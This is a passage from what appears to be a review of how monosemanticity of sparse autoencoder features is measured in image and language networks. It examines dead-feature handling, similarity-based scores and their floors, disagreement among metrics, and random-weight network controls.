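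Jacquier and colleagues print the number of dead features beside each monosemanticity score, so readers can correct for them. In one SAE, 200 of 8,192 features were dead. Among the active features, the share of a feature's activations that fell in its main class averaged 0.240. Counting the dead features as zero would lower this average to about 0.234. One of the new penalties raised the average among active features to 0.242 but also increased the number of dead features to 238. Less than half of that 0.002 gain remains when dead features are counted as zero.

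In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) average only over features with non-zero scores. In one setting this left 1,811 of 6,144 features, although only 0.3% had never fired during training. An average can therefore leave out most of the dictionary even when few features are dead.

Channels rarely go through filters like these. Zimmermann and colleagues and La Rosa and colleagues, for example, sampled channels at random from the networks they studied. If a study filters only the features, part of their advantage over channels may come from the filter. Applying the same filter to both only partly solves this, because channels are much denser. The best bus channel that Gale and colleagues tested was active on 83% of images without a bus. In the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron was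 active on about 42% of random tokens, so a 10% cutoff would remove most neurons. The fairest main comparison keeps every feature and every channel. A second comparison, between features and channels of similar density, could then show how much of the difference comes from sparsity.

### Selection before training

The choice of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Gorton sampled positions with probability proportional to the size of their activations, which favored strongly active positions. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead trained SAEs for vision transformers on randomly drawn patches.

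Suppose an image has 784 positions, of which 700 show plain background with an activation of size 1 and 84 show an object with an activation of size 10. Background makes up 89% of the image, but under Gorton's rule it makes up 45% of the training data (700 out of 1,540). The object gets even more weight in the loss, because the errors are squared. If the SAE is off by the same percentage everywhere, an object position adds 100 times as much squared error as a background position. Each object position also appears in the training data ten times as often, so it has 1,000 times the influence on training.

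This doesn't weaken Gorton's finding that new curve detectors exist. But training gives the SAE little incentive to learn features for weak signals such as faint textures, and a random sample of the dictionary can't include features the SAE never learned. Sampling the training data this way also distorts densities. A feature that fires only on the whole object has a density of 55% in the training data but 11% in the image.

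Gorton says one training change seemed to help avoid dead features, but doesn't report how many features were dead or dense. Measuring every feature's density on positions sampled evenly from new images would give both counts. Training a second SAE on evenly sampled positions would show whether the oversampling had kept any features out of the dictionary.

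## Similarity scores for image features and the choices inside them

Comparing features with channels requires a score for every unit, but nobody has labels for thousands of features. Researchers who study image networks often instead collect the images that activate a unit and use a second network to measure how similar the images are. If they are similar, the unit probably responds to one thing.

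### The five strongest images

Klindt and colleagues call their version the interpretability index. For each channel or direction, they take the five images that activate it most and average the similarity of the ten possible pairs:

$$\mathrm{II} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{1\le j<k\le 5}\mathrm{sim}(x_j,x_k)$$

Their main similarity measure is LPIPS, which compares how an existing image network responds to two pictures. To check it against human judgments, they repeated the two-image task of Zimmermann and colleagues, using LPIPS to make the choices. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, its agreement with people reached an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was worse in later layers, so they ran their main comparison on an early layer. That comparison used the same ResNet-50 as the rest of their work, which was trained on the small CIFAR-10 images.

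SAE directions scored higher than channels there, but lower than the K-means clustering directions. The best SAE setting had a mean of −0.0188, against −0.0159 for K-means, in arbitrary units where values closer to zero are better. K-means sorts the activation vectors into groups and uses the center of each group as a direction. It has no sparsity penalty and doesn't rebuild a vector from several parts.

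An SAE's higher score than the channels on this index is therefore only weak evidence of the SAE's merit, because clustering, a simpler method, outscores the channels by more. The gap between channels and clusters appeared even in a network with random weights.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAE, though. The images nearest a cluster's center have similar activations by construction, and an early layer encodes many of the colors and textures that LPIPS compares. The SAE was also an early design, trained on one averaged vector for each of 50,000 images. The result shows that the index gives high scores to any method that groups similar images, but not that clusters describe the layer better than a modern SAE would.

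An index based on five images is also easy to raise by searching many candidates, because some will have five similar top images by luck. Klindt and colleagues summed the activity of every pair of channels in a 256-channel layer, which gave 32,640 sums. Most sums scored lower than the better of their two channels, but a good fraction scored higher, and the paper illustrates the two largest gains.

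The dog-head feature would score highly on the index, just as it would look monosemantic in any display of its top images, although 90% of the images that activate it show something else.

### Weighting every image by its activation

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoid choosing a number of top images. Their MonoSemanticity Score uses every pair of images in a dataset and gives more weight to pairs that both activate the feature strongly:

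$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

Here *s*_nm is the cosine similarity between images *n* and *m* according to the judging network, and *ã*_n is feature *k*'s activation on image *n*, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The score was tested mainly on CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions, with another transformer, DINOv2, as the judging network.

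Suppose any two dog heads have a similarity of 0.6 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. Dog heads supply 31% of the dog-head feature's total activation, so pairs of dog heads get about 9% of the weight, and the score is about 0.06. An index that used the same similarities but only the top five images would be 0.6. The weighted score is lower because it includes the weak activations on unrelated images, which the top-five index leaves out.

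To compare the score with human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of images and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Each set contained the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit. They collected three answers from a pool of 71 people for each of 1,000 pairs of sets. The majority answer matched the score for 82.8% of pairs. Agreement rose from 56.6% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

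This is good evidence that the score tracks visible similarity, but the participants never saw moderately activating images. They would have called the dog-head feature pure, and the study would have counted its low score as an error. The 82.8% is also based on the assumption that all differences between 0 and 0.9 are equally common. In one of the CLIP dictionaries, the scores had a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so most pairs of features probably differ by less than 0.3. For differences between 0.1 and 0.3, people agreed with the score only about two-thirds of the time.

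A feature with two meanings can get the same similarity score as a feature with one. Suppose a feature fires equally for two species of bird, and images of the same species have a similarity of 0.6 while images of different species have a similarity of 0. Half the pairs are of the same species, so the score is about 0.3. A feature for wheels on any vehicle might also score 0.3 because the vehicles look different, even though it responds to one describable thing.

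An experiment in an earlier version of the paper illustrates this bias toward narrow features. The researchers trained an SAE on photographs of plants and animals, using a nested design called Matryoshka, in which the first few features must give a rough reconstruction by themselves. The first three features had an average score of 0.06, and the last and largest group averaged 0.24. The images that activated the later features also tended to show more closely related species. The early features may be just as monosemantic as the later ones but cover broader categories.

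### Why a feature that responds to everything doesn't score zero

Consider four photographs, two of dogs and two of cars. The two dogs have a similarity of 0.8, as do the two cars, while each dog and car have a similarity of 0.2. The average over all six pairs is 0.4. (The rescaling needs at least one image with a different activation, so add a blank photograph that doesn't activate any of the features below. It gets no weight.)

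| What the feature responds to | Score |
|---|---|
| Both dogs, equally | 0.80 |
| Both dogs at 1 and both cars at 0.5 | 0.43 |
| All four photographs, equally | 0.40 |
| One dog and one car, equally | 0.20 |

A feature that responds equally to every image carries no information about an image's subject, yet it scores 0.40, the average similarity of the dataset. This average is effectively the minimum for features that respond broadly, and a feature that responds twice as strongly to dogs as to cars scores barely above it. A feature that responds only to a few dissimilar images can score lower.

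The score's floor affects comparisons between features and the network's own units. In an appendix to the earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the original units in CLIP's last layer have a mean score of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of 0.0002, so the score hardly distinguishes one unit from another.

The rescaling probably explains much of this. CLIP's units can have negative activations, so an ordinary activation ends up near the middle of the rescaled range instead of at zero. Suppose a unit's activations are normally distributed and range from four standard deviations below the mean to four above. A typical image then gets a rescaled activation of 0.5, and the 1% of images that activate the unit most strongly average only about 0.83. If that 1% were all pictures of parrots, with a similarity of 0.6 to each other, they would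 raise the unit's score by less than 0.0002.

Such a unit isn't monosemantic over its full range, so a low score is defensible. But the score would be almost as low if the unit's strongest activations were all for one subject as if they were for several. Some of the large gap in scores between original units and SAE features therefore reflects how often each kind of unit is active, not how many subjects it mixes.

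This problem affects channels in a convolutional network less if they are measured after a ReLU, because their lowest activation is usually zero and stays there. A channel that is active on 80% of photographs would still score near the floor unless its activations varied a lot. Adding a set of features with the same density but randomly assigned images would show how much of the gap comes from density alone.

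### The network that judges similarity

A little algebra shows why the floor depends on the judge. Let **e**_n be the judge's vector for image *n*, scaled to length 1. For a feature that is active on many images, the score is approximately

$$\mathrm{MS}_k \approx \left\lVert\frac{\sum_n \tilde a_n\,\mathbf{e}_n}{\sum_n \tilde a_n}\right\rVert^2$$

The similarity score is the squared length of the average image vector, with each image weighted by the feature's activation on it. If the vectors point in many directions, they mostly cancel and the average is short. But some networks give every image vector a large component in the same direction. Averaging doesn't remove that component, so every feature gets a higher score, whatever it responds to.

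Filus and Pokuciński measured this effect for three judges. The average similarity between two images was 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. They then used each judge to score SAEs trained on each of the three networks. CLIP gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest, whichever network the features came from. Their DINOv3 model is a ConvNeXt, so these results include features from a convolutional network.

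Researchers can correct for much of the difference by subtracting the floor from each score and dividing the result by 1 minus the floor. The table does this for two Matryoshka dictionaries that Pach and colleagues trained on CLIP's last layer. The floor is the average score of the original units, which is 0.0135 for DINOv2 and 0.4812 for CLIP.

| Features per original unit | Judge | Average score | Corrected score |
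|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | DINOv2 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 4 | CLIP | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 64 | DINOv2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 64 | CLIP | 0.54 | 0.11 |

Before the correction, the smaller dictionary's monosemanticity score is nearly three times as high when similarity is measured with CLIP as when it is measured with DINOv2. After the correction, the two scores are roughly equal. A score of 0.6 therefore means little unless the paper also gives the dataset's average similarity.

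The floor also depends on which photographs are used. Images in a dataset of only birds will be more similar on average than images in one with a thousand kinds of object, so the same feature could score higher on the birds without being any more monosemantic.

Using a network to score its own features creates a different problem, because an SAE feature is a direction in the network's activation space, so images that activate it strongly already have something in common in that space. Filus and Pokuciński scored features this way in their main comparison of dictionaries. A separate model, such as the DINOv2 model that Pach and colleagues used to score CLIP features, provides a more independent test.

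Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no judge. They describe each image by the set of SAE features whose activation on it exceeds their average activation in training. The similarity of two images is the number of features they share, divided by the number active on either. A feature's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate it.

This removes the outside network but evaluates the dictionary using its own features. Suppose two unrelated images share one active feature and each has five others. Their similarity is 1/11, or about 0.09. If the dictionary contained ten copies of the shared feature, the similarity would be 10/20, or 0.5, although the images would be no more alike. Nanda's near-copies show that duplication on this scale can happen, at least in a language model. Filus and Pokuciński recommend also checking how much the original network's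 activations vary among the images that activate a feature, which would help expose such cases.

### Best features, average features and missing features

The scores for individual features still have to be reduced to one number for the whole dictionary. The main table in Pach and colleagues' paper gives the highest score in each dictionary. For CLIP's last layer, the best original unit scores 0.01, and the best feature in a Matryoshka SAE of the same width scores 0.82. When the SAE has 64 times as many features, its best feature scores 1.00.

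The average scores rise from 0.16 in the narrowest of these SAEs to 0.23 in the one with four features per original unit, then fall to 0.13 in the widest. Readers who saw only the best scores would conclude that the widest dictionary is the most monosemantic, even though its average score is lower than that of the narrowest.

The highest score tends to rise with the number of features even when the typical feature stays the same, and the widest dictionary has 49,152 features while the narrowest has 768. The lowest score also became more extreme, falling from 0.01 to −0.12. Rare features probably contribute to both extremes. If a feature is active on only two photographs, its score is the similarity between them, which will be close to 1 for near-duplicates. Koala close-ups, one of the clearest examples in the paper, score 0.9, so a score of 1.00 suggests images that are almost identical.

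Pach and colleagues plot the score of every feature and report that about 90% of the features in the SAE of the same width score higher than the original units. They also point out that wider dictionaries contain more high-scoring features, even though the proportion falls. That number matters to someone searching for one clean feature to use, but the average matters more to someone who wants to read the whole dictionary.

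The weighted average is undefined for a feature that never fires, because all its weights are zero, so researchers must choose how to treat such features when averaging over the dictionary. Filus and Pokuciński average only non-zero scores, which in one setting kept about 30% of the features. If those features averaged 0.10, the average over the whole dictionary would be about 0.03, counting the rest as zero.

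### Scores that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues found a lack of agreement among scores for vision transformers when they compared seven measures across 27 SAEs, covering three SAE designs, three networks and three datasets. The measures included reconstruction quality, sparsity, the MonoSemanticity Score and the explanation score, which tests how well a written explanation predicts a feature's activations. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and none of those three included the MonoSemanticity Score or the explanation score.

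Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because most of the measures describe the dictionary's accuracy or geometry, and an accurate dictionary isn't necessarily easy to understand. The important disagreement is between the two measures designed to assess interpretability more directly.

That comparison has a serious weakness, because the researchers calculated the MonoSemanticity Score by dividing by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. An earlier version of Pach and colleagues' paper printed the same formula, but its main results match those in the final version, so the team had evidently used the weighted average. Dividing by the number of pairs greatly lowers the scores of sparse features. If a feature is fully active on 1% of images and those images are identical, its weighted average is 1, but dividing by the number of pairs gives 0.0001. A feature that is fully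 active on a random half of a dataset with an average similarity of 0.1 would get 0.025, which is 250 times as high.

The published scores follow the pattern this error would produce. For every combination of network and dataset, the SAE design with the most active features scores highest and the one with the fewest scores lowest. Scores are always higher on the bird dataset than on the two more varied ones, as expected if their floors differ. Each network also had a different judge, and the network judged by SigLIP, another model trained on images and captions, always scores highest. Density, dataset and judge could therefore explain much of the variation that Chiaburu and colleagues compared with the explanation score.

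In one of the SAE designs, about half of the features are active at once, and the similarity between feature directions is the same to four decimal places on all three datasets. This suggests that training barely moved the directions from their random starting values.

The explanation score has better support, but still not much. Randomly shuffling the captions among image patches lowered it from about 0.35 to −0.01, so it does depend on what the patches show. In a user study, 16 people explained two features and predicted their activations on 20 images. Six of the images didn't activate the feature, and the researchers analyzed them separately. Across the other 14, people's scores and the language model's correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Two features are too few to show whether the score ranks features as people would.

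The study is convincing evidence that reconstruction and sparsity can't substitute for interpretability. It doesn't show whether a correctly normalized similarity score would agree with the explanation score. Comparing the two scores across individual features in one dictionary would test this while keeping the judge, dataset and training method the same.

Filus and Pokuciński compared their score with the MonoSemanticity Score feature by feature. The rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across all 18 SAEs for the convolutional DINOv3 model, and from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. The two scores rank features in a similar order in most dictionaries, but both are higher when images resemble one another, so they could share mistakes. Two DINOv3 features with visibly mixed top images, one for islands and musical instruments and the other for animals, textures, boats and food, had MonoSemanticity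 Scores of around 0.3, which the researchers considered relatively high.

Human annotations let researchers calculate a feature's specificity and sensitivity directly, without relying on similarity. Chiaburu and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by Klotz and colleagues that compares SAE features with concepts people have labeled in photographs of birds and everyday scenes. In such a comparison, though, a feature for something nobody labeled will look like a failure, as the DNA feature did when the labeling rule missed sequences containing spaces.

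### Cheap comparisons under fixed conditions

Similarity scores are still useful because they are much cheaper than the alternatives. According to Klindt and colleagues, the human experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues cost $12,000. A similarity score needs neither participants nor labels. Although 50,000 images make about 1.25 billion pairs, the average-vector form of the MonoSemanticity Score requires only one pass through the images.

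The scores also work better for ranking features than as absolute values. When Pach and colleagues repeated their comparison with human choices using CLIP, its scores matched those choices about as often as DINOv2's did. CLIP's high floor raises the scores of both features in a pair, so it doesn't necessarily change which one scores higher. The interpretability index also passed a simple test of relative scoring. When Klindt and colleagues gradually moved a direction from one cluster center toward another, the index fell sharply in between, so it can distinguish the clusters from arbitrary directions nearby.

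Filus and Pokuciński tested whether the scores predict anything about how features can be used. They trained a simple classifier on each SAE's features, removed the features with the largest weights for a class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. Across the 18 SAEs for the convolutional DINOv3 model, the average MonoSemanticity Score correlated with the fall in accuracy at between 0.88 and 0.92, depending on how many features they removed. For CLIP, the correlation was 0.72 when they removed one feature and had disappeared by the time they removed 32.

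The DINOv3 result suggests that a team could use the score to choose between SAE settings before paying for human ratings. However, the 18 SAEs differed in how many features could be active at once. An SAE with fewer active features may concentrate the evidence for a class in a few features, so removing those would have a larger effect whether or not each had a single meaning. Comparing SAEs with the same number of active features would separate the effect of that number from the effect of features having a single meaning.

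## Untrained networks as a control

Even a perfect similarity score couldn't separate what a network learned from what was already in the photographs. To separate them, researchers can repeat the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. The copy has the same layers and receives the same images, but it has had no training. The argument for this control has three premises and a conclusion:

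1. A network with random weights has learned nothing from data.
2. Its features look as monosemantic as those of the trained network.
3. An observation that is just as likely without learning as with it is no evidence of learning.
4. Therefore, the monosemantic look of the trained network's features is no evidence that they reflect what the network learned.

Experiments are needed to tell whether an untrained network's features look as monosemantic as a trained network's, and the difference may be one of degree. Suppose 70% of features look monosemantic in the trained network and 60% in the untrained one. Someone shows you a monosemantic-looking feature without saying which network it came from. If both networks were equally likely at the start, the odds that it came from the trained one are now 7 to 6, only slightly better than even. If only 5% of the untrained network's features looked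 monosemantic, the odds would be 14 to 1.

The trained network's features may well be monosemantic, and the network may have learned a great deal. The argument implies only that researchers need evidence other than the features' appearance to show either.

### From saliency maps to dead salmon

The test became well known through work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that these maps can still look plausible after researchers randomize the network's weights. The 2025 paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to social emotions.

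Doing better than chance is a much easier test than doing better than a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes running 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the activations could then predict better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative. This BERT had learned nothing about sentiment, but reviews contain words like "awful" and "superb", and a random network can produce different activations for different words. A researcher who compared the result only with chance might conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

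### What training changes in a convolutional network

The best evidence from convolutional networks comes from an untrained version of the ResNet-50 that Klindt and colleagues used for their interpretability index. Directions found by clustering were more interpretable than channels even in this network, which had not learned any concepts. This undermines the argument for superposition that the advantage of directions over channels shows a network has packed learned concepts into directions that don't line up with its channels.

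Training changed what the units responded to. In the untrained network, color similarity was a good guide to which images would activate a channel or direction, while in the trained network object class was a better guide. A score that only measures whether the images that activate a unit look alike could miss this change.

This experiment used clusters, not SAE features, so it leaves open how monosemantic an SAE's features would look on the untrained network.

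The evidence about what training does to individual channels is stronger. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) followed the last convolutional layer of AlexNet as the network learned to recognize places. Detectors for objects and parts of objects began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, or 2.56 million images counting repeats. Some channels settled early, including one that detected snowy mountains by step 2,446. Two others first detected roads, then switched to cars and airplanes.

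The same researchers retrained a network on places after it had been trained on ImageNet. One channel went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and 117 of the layer's 256 channels changed their concept in some way. Network Dissection's labels can be poor, as the supposed bus detectors in GoogLeNet showed, but it used the same photographs to label the channels each time, so the change from dogs to waterfalls must come from the weights.

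Some differences between networks are weaker evidence. The same work describes a network trained to add color to black-and-white photographs, which developed almost no color detectors. The researchers take this as a sign that units represent what a network needs for its task, but a copy with random weights would have no color detectors either, because the input has no color.

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains an SAE on an untrained convolutional network. The closest recent test in vision, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, uses a trained vision transformer and randomizes the SAE instead.

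### How a random filter becomes a color detector

Simple arithmetic explains much of why random weights can produce coherent top images for units in the first layer of a convolutional network.

A filter multiplies each pixel in a small patch by a weight and adds up the results. Let *w*_{c,k} be its weight for color *c* (red, green or blue) at position *k* in the patch, and let *x̄*_c be the average amount of that color in the whole image. Ignoring the image's edges, the filter's average output before the ReLU is

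$$\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{k} w_{c,k}\Big)\,\bar{x}_c$$

The inner sum is a single number for each color, so the filter's average response depends only on the image's average color, even when the weights are random. Suppose the weights add up to 4 for red, −2 for green and −3 for blue. A close-up of a tomato, with average red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, gets an average response of 2.5. A lawn (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) gets −0.4, and a sky (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) gets −2.1. The filter's top nine images might be tomatoes, strawberries and fire engines, and a person looking at them would probably call it a detector for red things.

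About one random filter in four will have three sums with the same sign and respond mainly to bright images or mainly to dark ones. Klindt and colleagues also averaged activations over the image, so this may partly explain why color worked so well for their untrained network. But the formula is exact only for the first convolution, and their layer comes after several convolutions and ReLUs.

Convolution also helps, because a patch of fur produces the same response in the top left corner of an image as in the middle. Even an untrained network therefore gives matching patches the same activation vector wherever they appear, so a dictionary can group the patches.

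Deeper random layers tend to preserve similarity too. For a wide layer of normally distributed random weights followed by a ReLU, two input vectors at an angle θ produce outputs with a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

Inputs with a similarity of 0.9 come out at 0.91, those at 0.5 at 0.61, and unrelated inputs, at 0, at 0.32. The order stays the same, so the patches most alike in the photograph remain most alike in the layer. But the differences shrink with depth. After ten such layers, even unrelated inputs have a similarity of about 0.87, unless normalization layers counteract this. Features from a deep untrained layer might therefore look worse than features from a shallow one, so researchers should compare each trained layer with its untrained counterpart rather than with a single figure for the whole network.

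The SAE is another source of structure, because it is trained on data even when the network isn't. In 1996, Olshausen and Field learned a sparse code from natural images with no network in between. Its units resembled cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. An SAE trained on an untrained network's activations could find edges in much the same way.

Klindt and colleagues cite Frankle and colleagues as showing that untrained convolutional networks represent images usefully. But Frankle and colleagues kept only the filters random. They trained the batch normalization parameters, which rescale and shift each channel, so their networks were partly trained.

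This control matters most for features that respond to simple visual properties. One of the five features Gorton displayed from InceptionV1 responds to brightness gradients, which are present in the photograph itself and could easily remain detectable after a few random layers. A feature that responds to curves within a narrow range of orientations seems less likely to appear by accident, though this is a guess. Researchers could test it directly by showing Gorton's computer-drawn curves to an untrained InceptionV1 and checking whether the features of an SAE trained on that network cover the same range of orientations.

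### A one-layer language model with shuffled weights

The evidence about SAEs on untrained networks comes from language models. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model. Shuffling keeps the same set of weights in each matrix, so any difference must come from how they are arranged.

Many of the new features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code or LaTeX (a system for typesetting mathematics), but in ways that seemed arbitrary. The researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for most features that responded to more than one token. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

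Klindt and colleagues cite this experiment to make nearly the opposite point, that untrained models also have directions more interpretable than their neurons. Both readings can be right. A feature for "nature" is easy to interpret, probably easier than most neurons, but it shows only that the word appears repeatedly in the text.

The comparison rests on the researchers' own inspection, and they knew which dictionary came from the shuffled model. They published the features so readers could check. A blinded comparison like the one they ran between features and neurons would have been more convincing.

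*Towards Monosemanticity* needs the same control for its evidence that features recur across models. The paper searches a second language model for a counterpart to every feature, not only the Arabic one. The median correlation between activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, which is good evidence that the features aren't accidents of one training run. But two models with shuffled weights would presumably both have a feature for "span", and those features would also be highly correlated. Without the figure for a pair of shuffled models, readers can't tell how much of the 0.72 reflects learning and how much reflects the text both models were given.

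### Explanation scores for the Pythia models

The result that made this control prominent for SAEs came from larger models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

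- The model as it was before its first training step.
- The trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance.
- The same replacement, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start and end of the model.

They also included a noise control, a trained model that received a new random vector every time a token appeared. Since "cat" had a different vector at every occurrence, the model's features shouldn't have had any consistent meaning.

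They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model explain each one. They then gave the model texts with some tokens marked, and it judged from the explanation whether the marks were in the right places. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgment. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed close to 0.5.

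Heap and colleagues report that random versions of smaller models, such as the one with 70 million parameters, scored relatively low, and that the gap narrowed as models grew. This may partly reconcile their results with those from the one-layer model. Dictionary size is one possible reason. Their SAEs have 64 features for each dimension of the layer, which gives 32,768 features for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionaries have enough features for every token to have its own. But when they varied the dictionary for the 160-million-parameter model from 12,288 to 98,304 features, the scores hardly changed, so dictionary size can't be the whole explanation.

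The scores may also be similar because the test is insensitive. For the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained some SAEs with only two features per dimension and four features active at a time. These SAEs were clearly worse at reconstruction, but their explanation scores stayed close to those of the normal SAEs. If the score hardly changes after such a drastic reduction, it may also miss real differences between trained and random networks.

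### Features for "Stark" and "papers"

Heap and colleagues print examples that show what the scores do not measure. In the random versions of the largest model, separate features fire on "papers", "small" and "tasks". Another fires on "Stark" in the names of a town in Mississippi, a lighting company and the superhero Tony Stark. The automatic explanation for this feature, "nouns for people or entities with authority over something", is plainly wrong.

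The "Stark" feature responds to one describable thing, so it is monosemantic in the sense used here, but it isn't evidence that the model represents anything about towns or superheroes. Similarly, the random image filter for red responds to tomatoes and fire engines without any information about vegetables or vehicles.

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens:

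$$H=-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t$$

Here *p*_t is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token *t*. A feature that fires on a single token has entropy 0, while one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has entropy of about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to more abstract properties. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

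Entropy is more useful when combined with the explanation score, because high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. The noise control had consistently high entropy, with features that fired on many different tokens in no explainable pattern. In the random models, features that fired on more varied tokens tended to have worse explanations. Only the trained model also had features that fired on many different tokens and still had good explanations.

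The entropy calculation covers only each feature's top-activating examples, so, like any display of top images, it can miss weak activations on other tokens.

Images have no tokens, so a convolutional version would need a different measure. Researchers could train a simple model to predict each feature's activation from the average color, brightness and edge directions of the image patch. If this model predicts a feature well, the feature probably needs no learned knowledge of objects. Features that people can describe but the simple model can't predict would count as evidence of learning.

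### Sparse inputs and sparse networks

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for the readable features in random networks. One is that the input is already a combination of a few items from a large set, and the network passes this structure on. If **x** is the input, **z** is a list of mostly zero amounts, *D* is a dictionary and **ε** is a little noise, then

$$\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\quad\Rightarrow\quad W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}+W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

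Multiplying by the random weights *W* changes the dictionary from *D* to *WD* but does not change **z**. An SAE that recovers **z** from the output will find the same items as in the input. A convolution is also a multiplication by a weight matrix, so the same argument applies to image patches up to the ReLU, which is nonlinear.

The other explanation is that the network itself makes its activations sparser. Heap and colleagues created artificial data from 512 known items in 256 dimensions, with about five items present at a time, and compared it with random noise of the same mean and spread. SAEs could describe the artificial data much more sparsely than the noise. After both had passed through a small network with random weights, SAEs could describe the noise almost as sparsely as the artificial data.

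The researchers leave open which explanation matters more. Explanation scores in their noise control were close to chance, which suggests that sparsity from the network isn't enough for readable features. If an input never repeats, a feature has nothing consistent to respond to. The comparison is imperfect because the noise control used trained weights and its SAEs reconstructed the activations badly. But it makes sense that the recurring content, whether a word or a patch of red, has to come from the data.

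A network's design also affects how much of the input reaches its deeper layers. Heap and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. The original token embedding stays in this total, so a single-token feature is possible even in the last layer of a random model. ResNet-50 has similar shortcuts around its layers, but InceptionV1 doesn't. An untrained ResNet-50 might therefore have more readable features in its deeper layers than an untrained InceptionV1, and one network's control might not work for the other.

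### Tests that do separate trained from random

Some tests do produce a clear difference between trained and untrained networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for features in the raw dimensions of three language models, without an SAE. The researchers repeated the search on copies of the models with random weights. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to chance.

| Model | Trained score | Random score | Features scoring at least 0.75 in the random model |
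|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The random models had about a third to a half of the trained models' advantage over chance. The researchers attribute this to similar tokens having similar embeddings, a similarity that random weights partly preserve. A separate search without labels found only one candidate feature in the three random models. Its tokens included "widely", "itched" and "installed", and the researchers could find no common meaning among them.

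This is a much clearer separation than in the Pythia experiments, but the two methods measure different things. An explanation can be written to fit whatever a feature does, so a feature for "papers" gets full credit, while a search for particular kinds of feature gives no credit for anything else. The experiment also used only one random start for each model.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether features reappear when an SAE is retrained. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. A feature counted as stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a feature pointing in a similar direction (cosine similarity of 0.7 or more). About half of the features were stable, and roughly a tenth reappeared in 5% of the SAEs or fewer.

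On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, and this held over a wide range of similarity cutoffs. Automatic explanations could still score highly. This may be partly because the explanation test is easy. According to the paper, 12 of the 14 test texts for each feature are either top-activating texts or texts sampled by activation strength. If all 12 activate the feature, a model that always answered "active" would be right 86% of the time.

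One possible reason that readable features fail to reappear is that these SAEs have only 16,384 features, while GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. If each SAE has features for a different subset of tokens, all the features could be readable even though few of them reappear in another SAE.

Stability isn't a general test of learning, though. An untrained convolutional network has only a few strong color directions, and every SAE might find the same ones. Features can also be unstable for reasons other than a lack of learning. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of the trained GPT-2 together cover much the same space from one SAE to the next, even though the individual directions change. A continuous property, such as the orientation of a curve, could produce this pattern if each SAE divides it at different points.

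Feature stability also depends on the type of SAE. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed number of active features, up to 81% of the trained model's features were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable. Results from a trained and an untrained network are therefore comparable only if they come from the same type of SAE.

### A random network still computes something

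One objection to the control is that a random network does perform a computation, even if a simple one, and an SAE may describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility. A random filter whose weights favor red does respond to red, so it would be a mistake to call the resulting feature an illusion.

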